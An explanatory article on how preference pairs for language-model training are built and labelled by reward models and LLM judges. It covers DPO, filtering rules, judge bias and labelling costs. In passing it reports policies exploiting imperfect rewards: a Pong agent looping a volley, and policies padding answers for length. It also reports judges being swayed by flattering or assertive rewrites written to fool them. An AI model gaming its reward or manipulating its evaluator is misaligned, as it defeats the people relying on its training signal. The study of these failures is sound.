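# Automatic preference labels from reward models and language-model judges: cost, sampling and agreement with people

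## What are preference pairs, reward models and LLM judges?

A preference pair is a language-model training example made up of an instruction, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and then from examples of instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Those earlier examples give the model answers to imitate, and a preference pair also shows it a worse answer to avoid. The label can come from a person, but it now often comes from another model. This may be a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to pick the better response. The person or model that assigns the label is called the labeller, and the model being trained is called the policy.

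Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a message from a user who is panicking about a presentation they must give tomorrow. One response tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress first, then suggests one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember. If a person reads both and picks the second, the preference pair consists of the user's message, the second response as chosen and the first as rejected. The label doesn't show how much better the second response is, or whether it is any good. Lambert notes that both responses in a pair can be wrong and the policy can still learn from the difference. Some labelling forms include a five- or eight-step scale for strength of preference, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before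 training.

### Why people compare instead of grading

People use scales such as marks out of ten differently. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a statistical study, lists the usual defects of direct scores: evaluators have biases that may shift over time, and some mark generously while others mark conservatively. Comparing two responses removes the effect of generosity, because a generous evaluator is generous to both.

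Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparisons against scores on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Across various tasks, comparisons contained less noise per judgement than scores and typically took less time. They also conveyed less information, so comparing is better only where its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

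In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They then ran a test that used each task's true reward in place of human judgment. On the robot tasks, a model fitted to comparisons still did much better than one fitted to the exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Some of the advantage of comparisons therefore comes from how the model is fitted, rather than from how people grade.

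### From comparisons to a score

Training often needs a number, and a comparison supplies only a choice. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

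The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the sympathetic response above scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 of 100 comparisons will favour the sympathetic response. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

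The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 0.82. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to an instruction leaves every preference unchanged. A score of 2.0 on one instruction and 1.0 on another therefore do not show which response is better.

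The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption that people's choices do not always fit. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people tend to favour A over B, B over C and C over A. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two numbers grows, but people make mistakes even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. That lowers the predicted 0.82 to 0.79 and caps the prediction at 0.95, however large the gap.

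A reward model supplies the scores. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. They then fit it to a collection of comparisons by minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood estimation, adjusting its weights to make the choices in the data jointly as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for a pair is 0.20 if the model scores the chosen response 1.5 higher than the rejected one, and 1.70 if it scores the rejected response 1.5 higher. The larger loss leads to a larger correction. Most developers go through the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting.

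Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, which makes it useful as a labeller. It extrapolates each of these scores from the original comparisons.

### How the labels reach the policy

The older route is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

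average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and because the policy may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers. This method is also computationally demanding, since it needs at least a policy, a reference and a reward model (and a fourth model with PPO, the best-known algorithm), and the policy must generate text throughout training.

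Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution. The ideal policy takes the reference's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r = β log(π / π₀) + a term that depends only on the instruction

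where π is the probability of the response under the policy and π₀ its probability under the reference. The last term comes from the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same instruction, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

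The first ratio is the policy's probability of writing the chosen response divided by the reference's. The second is the same ratio for the rejected response. The logarithm of each ratio, multiplied by β, acts as a reward, and the loss uses the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The sigmoid turns that difference into the probability of the label, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to lower the loss, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

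At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The lead is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But when a label is wrong, the weighting pushes hardest where the policy had the order right. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. According to Lambert, both often become less likely in practice, with the rejected one falling further.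 The basic loss also doesn't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

Lambert reports that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in studies comparing the two, but that DPO remains common because it is simple and works from a fixed set of pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes using DPO after supervised fine-tuning, with a separate preference dataset for each of two model sizes.

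### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special architecture. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for evaluating chatbots and reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Its prompt contains the user's question and both answers, and tells the model to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth while disregarding the order and length of the answers. The model must write a short explanation and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie.

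A reward model's standard of quality comes from the comparisons used to fit it, so a developer who wants a different standard has to collect new comparisons and fit the model again. With an LLM judge, the developer can write the standard into the prompt and change it in minutes, although the judge's earlier training still affects how it applies the words. Some groups train models specifically for judging, but Lambert finds few of these in published training recipes.

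A reward model scores each response separately and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise judge reads both responses together, as *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, explains. The judge answers in text, often with reasons that a person can inspect. The two types overlap, since a judge can also grade a single response, and a developer can use the probability that the judge assigns to "A" as its next word as a score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes judges as "generative" reward models. It also counts a DPO-trained policy as an "implicit" reward model, since the policy's probability ratios amount to rewards, but notes that such policies generally score responses less well than purpose-built reward models.

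Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. A reward model processes each response once and returns a number without an explanation, so it needs less computation than a judge of the same size that reasons in text. Collecting the comparisons needed to train the reward model costs more than running it.

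### On-policy responses and responses from other models

The source of the responses is separate from the source of the labels. Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy itself, as it is when the developer collects the data. They are off-policy if they come from other models, such as a stronger model or the mix of models behind a public dataset. People who work on preference data use "on-policy" a little loosely and also apply it to responses from models closely related to the policy.

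The distinction matters because both training routes work best near the text that the policy actually produces. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy would rarely produce achieves little. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. DPO assumes that the responses came from the reference model. When they came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch.

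Developers differ on whether to use on-policy responses, which are generated by the model being trained. The Allen Institute for AI included them in the data for its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Lambert reports that, a year later, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so neither came from the model being trained.

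### How automatic labels arose

Early preference labels came from people. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, collected in under an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, more than the $25 spent on computing. OpenAI applied the same method to language in InstructGPT (2022), fitting a reward model to human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

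In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced human comparisons for harmlessness with 182,831 made by a language model. For each one, the model received a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, for choosing the less harmful response. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer rather than only its choice, which produced much better results. When the model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers had to limit them to between 40 and 60 percent. They then trained a single reward model on the human and automatic comparisons together and used it to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

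Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison was not quite even, because the older human labels tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a better statement of what the developers wanted.

In 2023 the method began to spread from harmlessness to general quality. UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, gave groups without a labelling budget preference data, and DPO let them train on it cheaply. Large laboratories still buy human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage, but smaller projects may not have that option. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled every response from the project's own fine-tuned models, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score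 them, and collected no human preference labels because the project lacked the resources.

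## How is a pair made from several sampled responses?

In most automatic pipelines, the developer samples several responses to each prompt and has a reward model or an LLM judge score them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. The developer then filters out pairs that look unreliable and trains the policy on the rest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe this pairing rule as conventional and say that five responses per prompt are enough for significant gains.

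Labellers are most likely to get the order wrong when two responses are close in quality, so pairing the best and worst responses makes the label most likely to be right. But the developer also spends money on the candidates in the middle, which are then thrown away.

### LLM-jp-4, from prompt to training

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) describes in detail how the Japanese project LLM-jp made preference data for two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Each model generated the responses for its own dataset, so the data were on-policy when training began. The project drew most prompts at random from its supervised fine-tuning data, which covered chat, mathematics, coding and other tasks in English and Japanese. The only new source was a set of safety-related instructions.

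For each prompt, they sampled four responses at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. A language model writes by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a lower one raises the chance of the most likely tokens and makes the four responses more alike. The top-p setting limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, which excludes the strangest continuations.

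The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. LLM-jp chose it for its licence, since the project makes training data only with models under open-source licences. It excludes Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models because their terms conflict, or may conflict, with its release policy. gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, so it was grading policies that had learned to imitate it.

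The judge scores one response at a time. It reads the conversation, the policy's reasoning and the final answer, writes a brief justification, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. The judge is prompted to mark responses down for repetition and filler, but not for short reasoning, because the LLM-jp-4 models can reason at low, medium or high effort.

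The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring one the rejected one. If several responses tie for the highest score, the program picks one of them at random. If several tie for the lowest, it picks up to two, so one prompt can produce two pairs. A pair then has to meet three conditions:

- the chosen response scores above 6;
- it scores at least 2 points more than the rejected response;
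- the longer response has at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter.

The minimum score removes prompts whose best response was mediocre, and the minimum gap removes pairs whose order may be due to noise in the scores. Liu and colleagues added the length limit because a policy can otherwise learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why does my bicycle chain slip when I pedal hard uphill?" The policy generates four responses, and the judge scores them.

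| Response | Content | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blames a worn chain and sprockets, and explains how to measure the wear with a ruler | 8 | 180 tokens |
| B | Blames a worn chain and sprockets, but gives no way to check | 7 | 150 tokens |
| C | Blames low tyre pressure | 4 | 140 tokens |
| D | Tells the user to oil the chain | 4 | 95 tokens |

A is the chosen response. C and D tie for last place, so the program forms two pairs, A–C and A–D. Both pass the score conditions, since A's score of 8 is above 6 and the gap in each pair is 4. The program keeps A–C, where A is 1.29 times as long as C, but drops A–D because A is 1.89 times as long as D. The prompt therefore yields one training example. B is not used, although a pair of B and C would also have passed every filter.

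The same prompt would yield no pair if the scores were 8, 8, 7 and 7, because the gap is only 1, or if they were 6, 5, 3 and 2, because no candidate scores above 6. The filters therefore remove prompts that the policy always answers well or always answers badly, leaving mostly prompts on which it sometimes succeeds.

The judge scores responses to safety-related instructions on a separate scale from 1 to 5. It must give a 1 or 2 if any part of a response is unsafe, even if the rest is useful. A 3 means the response is safe but unhelpful or has other major faults, and a 4 means it is safe with minor faults. The chosen response must score above 3 and beat the rejected one by at least 1 point. This prevents a safe but useless refusal from becoming the chosen response. It also allows pairs scored 5 and 4, in which both responses are safe by the judge's scale, so some of these pairs may teach general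 quality more than safety. The safety source supplies fewer than 1% of the pairs in either dataset.

The final datasets contain 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the larger one. These totals don't show how strict the filters were, because Liu and colleagues don't give the number of prompts they started with. Many sources contribute exactly 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs, which suggests that the number of pairs per source was also capped.

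On a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the larger model produced fewer pairs than the smaller one, and both produced fewer as reasoning effort increased. The smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high, while the larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324 at the same levels. This is probably because all four answers are right more often when the model is stronger or reasons more, which leaves no gap between them to learn from. A limit of 64,000 tokens per response may also have removed some of the longest reasoning.

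The researchers made two passes over the pairs using DPO, with β set to 0.5 and the fine-tuned model as the reference. At 256 pairs per update, that comes to only about 1,200 updates for the smaller model.

### Two earlier designs: UltraFeedback and SimPO

To make a dataset that anyone could use, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled responses from many models instead of one policy in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, which gave 255,864 responses. They drew the four at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included models of several sizes from the same family, because a reward model could learn to recognise a family's style instead of quality if every good response came from that family. To vary the responses further, they also gave each model a randomly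 drawn principle to follow.

GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of what each score meant and wrote a rationale for each score it gave. A response's overall score is the average of its four ratings. Because four responses can form six pairs, the dataset contains 340,025 pairs, more than five per instruction.

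In a separate pass, GPT-4 read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave a single overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these overall scores and another on the scores for four separate aspects. The two models did about equally well on three sets of human preferences. On the fourth, which contains answers to questions researched on the web, the model trained on aspect scores predicted 65.2% of human choices and the one trained on overall scores 62.0%. The researchers suggest that scoring separate aspects is more precise, or that seeing all four responses together keeps GPT-4's scoring consistent. Because the two methods differed in both ways, it's unclear which difference mattered.

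Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its responses. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the policy at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They did this once, before training, to bring the data closer to the policy's own outputs. The paper is mainly about SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, but later researchers also copied this way of making the data.

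The first version of this recipe used a small ranking model called PairRM. In July 2024 Meng and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and later work tends to follow that version. The change of labeller made a large difference on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a fixed set of reference answers. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy, the new labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. All nine training methods in the comparison improved, and DPO with the new labels beat SimPO with the old ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, the DPO model with the new labels scored 54.5%, compared with 68.7% for the starting model.

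A reward model's decimal scores almost never tie, so this recipe needs no rule for ties. It also sets no minimum score, whereas LLM-jp-4 requires the chosen response to score above 6. A developer can require a minimum gap between scores with either labeller, but a minimum score makes more sense with a judge, because the judge's scale has a written meaning that stays the same from prompt to prompt. Training a reward model on comparisons fixes only the differences between its scores for the same prompt.

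Even so, researchers have used average reward to decide which prompts to include. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and treated a low average reward as a sign of difficulty. This measure agreed more than 85% of the time with GPT-4o's four-level difficulty ratings of 800 prompts, so comparing average rewards across prompts seems to work. The researchers then made pairs from five responses per prompt and trained on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number of easier ones. Training raised a fine-tuned Tülu 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 24.2% with the hard prompts and to 29.5% with the easier ones. For both of the weaker models tested, training on all but the hardest quarter gave slightly better results than training on the full set. For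 the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hard and easier prompts gave almost the same result (34.3% and 34.8%). A developer with a weak policy may therefore benefit from leaving out prompts it can't yet answer, at least if the aim is general chat, which is mostly what AlpacaEval 2 measures.

### Separate scores or direct comparison

LLM-jp-4's judge scores each response separately (pointwise judging) instead of comparing two responses at a time (pairwise judging). Scoring n candidates takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With four candidates, that means 4 judgements for separate scoring, 6 for comparing every pair, and 12 for comparing every pair in both orders.

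To build a Chinese preference dataset, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, collected responses from 65 models to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have required 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so they grouped similar responses into five clusters and kept one from each, which left ten comparisons. They chose comparisons despite the extra work because, in their early experiments, scoring responses separately often gave similar ones identical marks.

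Their judge reads two responses and scores both for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, so the developer learns which is better and by how much. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a similar prompt, in which the judge compares two responses in a short explanation and then rates each from 1 to 9.

A judge that compares two responses directly picks up small differences, but these may have nothing to do with quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, and asked again. Across four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses directly and 9% when it scored them separately. The test didn't establish whether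 the original preferences were right.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used responses that all followed a set of formatting instructions correctly, as a program had confirmed. They asked the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right answer was a tie. Separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option. Identical scores, which Jin and colleagues saw as a defect, can therefore be correct. However, separate scoring is more vulnerable to responses written to fool the judge, according to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which describes a dataset of questions about European financial regulation.

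Whether it is better to score responses individually or compare them directly depends partly on how many are sampled per prompt. A developer who pairs the highest- and lowest-scored of several responses wants a wide gap between them, so a coarse scale that misses small differences does little harm. With only two responses per prompt, a tied score leaves no usable pair, so direct comparison helps more.

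Giving the judge a reference answer to compare each response with can make separate scoring more accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a test in which judges scored responses from 1 to 5 and the higher-scoring response counted as preferred. With a reference answer, the average agreement of 11 open-weight judges with human labels rose from 67.8% to 73.6%. Agreement rose less for the stronger judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 80.0% to 81.7%.

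### One order or both

A pairwise judge may favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Developers usually address this by running the judge twice with the positions swapped, but they then need a rule for combining the two answers. Jin and colleagues average the scores from the two orders. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, count a disagreement between the two orders as a tie when they compare finished models.

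These rules can treat the same pair differently. Suppose response A gets 8 and B gets 6 when A comes first, but A gets 6 and B gets 7 when B comes first. Averaging gives A 7 and B 6.5, so A becomes the chosen response. Under the stricter rule, the pair is a tie because each order favors a different response. Averaging keeps more pairs, including ones in which position influenced the scores as much as quality did.

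### Ties and disagreements

Some prompts require the judge to state a preference in nearly every case. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only if the two responses are indistinguishable. The judge also rates its confidence, which a developer could use to drop doubtful pairs.

Developers can also reduce ties by making scores finer. Averaging three whole-number scores from the same judge gives steps of a third of a point. If the judge's probabilities are available, the developer can instead weight each possible score by its probability, so that a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 becomes 7.4. Finer scores save pairs that would otherwise be discarded as ties, but a difference of a third of a point may be due to chance in one of the three runs.

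A stricter approach is to use several judges and keep only the pairs on which they agree. For *FinRegQA-EU*, two models answered each of 2,134 questions and three judges scored the answers separately. All three preferred the same answer on 858 questions, or 40.2%. The researchers also required at least one judge to score the two answers 1.5 or more points apart, which left 359 pairs, or 16.8% of the questions. Requiring agreement removes accidental errors by one judge but not errors that all three share, and it tends to leave pairs with an obvious difference.

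### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges for UltraFeedback and LLM-jp-4 both write reasons as well as scores, and LLM-jp-4's prompt asks for the reasons first. A language model writes one token at a time, based on the text so far, so the reasons can affect the score only if they come first.

Some judges give a score without reasons. With the pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge outputs only a number from 0 to 100, which takes a few tokens. Written reasons also make a judge's probabilities less useful by pushing them towards 0 or 1, as happened in Constitutional AI. A developer may therefore prefer a short answer for measuring the judge's confidence, but needs the explanation to check its mistakes.

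### The policy as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues trained one model to both answer instructions and judge answers, instead of using a separate labeller. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. Another fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores for the grading examples, and the researchers kept those whose ranking agreed with human rankings.

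In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts and the policy sampled four responses to each. The policy then graded each response three times for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, giving its reasoning and then a score out of 5. The researchers averaged the three scores and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, discarding the prompt if the two scores were equal. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, and the improved policy wrote and graded the responses for the next round.

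The first round produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts, and the second produced 6,942 from about 15,000. The share of prompts that produced a pair fell from roughly 79% to 46%. One possible reason is that the better policy gave more of its own responses the same score.

The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, without length adjustment, rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. A third round raised it to 23.0%, about half the gain of each earlier round, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off. The policy also became better at judging, as measured against human rankings. This is the method's main attraction, because a separate reward model stays the same unless someone retrains it.

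The policy improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. A model that makes an error while solving a problem may make the same error while grading the solution, give the wrong answer a high score, and train itself to repeat it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

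## What do sampling and labelling cost?

The cost of a preference pair is the cost of generating the candidate responses plus the cost of judging them. For one prompt with n candidates,

cost per prompt = n × (cost of one response) + (number of judgements) × (cost of one judgement)

With five candidates, scoring each response takes 5 judgements and comparing every pair takes 10, or 20 if each pair is judged in both orders. With 200 candidates, scoring takes 200 judgements and comparing every pair takes 19,900, or 39,800 in both orders.

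Companies that sell access to language models charge per token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). When an LLM judge scores a single response, the judgement therefore costs

(instruction + rubric + response) × input price + verdict × output price

where the rubric is the written description of what the judge should look for, and each item is measured in tokens. A comparison costs more because the judge has to read two responses.

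A developer who only needs the best and worst responses can skip many of the comparisons. The judge first splits the candidates into pairs and compares the two in each pair. It then looks for the best response among the winners and the worst among the losers. This takes 6 comparisons instead of 10 for five candidates, and 298 instead of 19,900 for 200 candidates. The shortcut relies on consistent verdicts, since one early mistake can eliminate the best response.

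The developer pays for every candidate but keeps only two per pair, discarding 3 when sampling 5 and 198 when sampling 200. Filters raise the cost per pair further because some prompts then produce no pair. The cost of a usable pair is the cost per prompt divided by the share of prompts that produce one. The FinRegQA-EU project kept a pair for 16.8% of its questions, so it paid for about six questions per pair.

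### A budget for 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, samples five responses of 600 tokens to each prompt, and gives the judge a 300-token rubric. The policy then generates 500,000 responses, or 300 million tokens.

Generating them is cheap if the developer runs the policy on rented hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) puts the cost of running open-weight models this way at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, or $36 to $105 for the whole set. That assumes the hardware is always busy. If it's busy only a quarter of the time, the cost is four times as high, about $140 to $420.

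The cost of using a judge depends on whether it scores responses individually or compares them in pairs. Scoring every response takes 500,000 calls of 1,100 input tokens each, or 550 million tokens. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 2 million calls of 1,700 input tokens each, or 3.4 billion tokens. If the judge also writes a 100-token verdict on each call, that adds 50 million output tokens for scoring and 200 million for comparing.

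Late 2026 prices for possible judges differ by a factor of 80. OpenAI's October price list, *Flagship models*, lists the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Stegmüller's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for the company's strongest public model. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which judged the responses for LLM-jp-4, cost $0.135 and $0.54 from one hosting company in November, according to the price tracker *CloudGPU API Pricing*.

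| Judge | Scoring each response | Comparing all pairs in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $80 | $440 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $100 | $570 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,600 | $8,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,200 | $17,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6,400 | $35,200 |

Comparing all pairs costs about 5.5 times as much as scoring each response separately. A judge could also read all five responses in one call, as GPT-4 did with four responses for UltraFeedback. It would then read the prompt and rubric once instead of five times, for a total of 350 million input tokens. If the output were as long as for separate scoring, labelling with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $1,200.

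OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for batch requests, which they don't process immediately. Preference data is rarely urgent, so a developer can usually take the discount, which cuts the cost of scoring with Sol from $1,600 to $800.

Caching can also save money when many requests begin with the same text, because the provider can store the text's processed form and charge much less to reuse it. The developer has to put the rubric first and the response last, since only an identical beginning can be reused. In this example, the rubric accounts for 150 million of the input tokens for scoring, which would cost about $15 at Sol's cached rate instead of $300. However, providers may not cache a text as short as 300 tokens, and caching saves more when the judge needs a long rubric or a reference document.

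The length of the judge's output can affect the cost more than either discount. Scoring would cost about $1,100 if Sol returned only a number, but $6,100 if it reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each score, with most of that spent on output. A developer who budgets only for the text the judge reads may therefore greatly underestimate the cost of using a model that reasons at length.

### What a reward model costs to run

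Without a rubric to read, a reward model processes 400 million tokens for the 500,000 responses.

The amount of computation gives an estimate of the running cost. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a reward model with 8 billion parameters would need about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 400 million tokens. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 400 trillion operations per second at 40% of its peak speed, so one chip would finish in about four and a half hours.

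EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 per hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, the scoring would cost about $12 to $16, or about $50 to $60 at a quarter of the assumed speed.

That is about a hundredth of the price of scoring with Sol, but it doesn't include the cost of building the reward model. A developer who collected 30,000 human comparisons at $1 each would spend $30,000 before scoring anything. Many developers avoid this expense by using a published reward model, as Meng and colleagues did for SimPO.

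### What people cost

Prices for human labels are harder to find than prices for models, because labelling companies often negotiate them privately. Lambert's 2026 estimate is $1 or more per label, and sometimes over $10. At those prices, comparing two responses to each of the 100,000 prompts once would cost at least $100,000, and over $1 million at the upper end. Choosing the best and worst of five responses takes more reading and would presumably cost more.

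The most detailed published comparison of human and automatic labels uses prices from 2023. An appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a label costs $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. The paper also shows that policies trained on the two kinds of label can perform about equally well.

The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The automatic price assumes that GPT-4 reads a prompt of 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning, once for each order of the summaries. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so

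2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057

Lee and colleagues based the price of human labelling on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, an average of about $0.11 per unit. The post and the two summaries came to 304 words, so labelling them would cost $0.67.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't cover the training of annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers, or the work of setting up the automatic labeller. It also leaves out several other costs:

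- **Generating the responses.** The summaries came from an existing dataset, so the estimate covers only labelling.
- **A second reading by the judge.** In the procedure that the paper describes, the model first writes its reasoning and then receives the whole prompt again, with the reasoning added, to give its preference. If the provider bills these as two requests, the automatic label costs about $0.11.
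- **Repeated human labels.** The $0.67 pays for one person's opinion. When Lee and colleagues had people evaluate their finished models, they used three raters for each item.
- **Checking the judge.** They tested their prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task that people had already labelled. A developer without such a dataset would have to buy one. At $1 per label, it would cost more than scoring all 500,000 responses in the example above with Sol.

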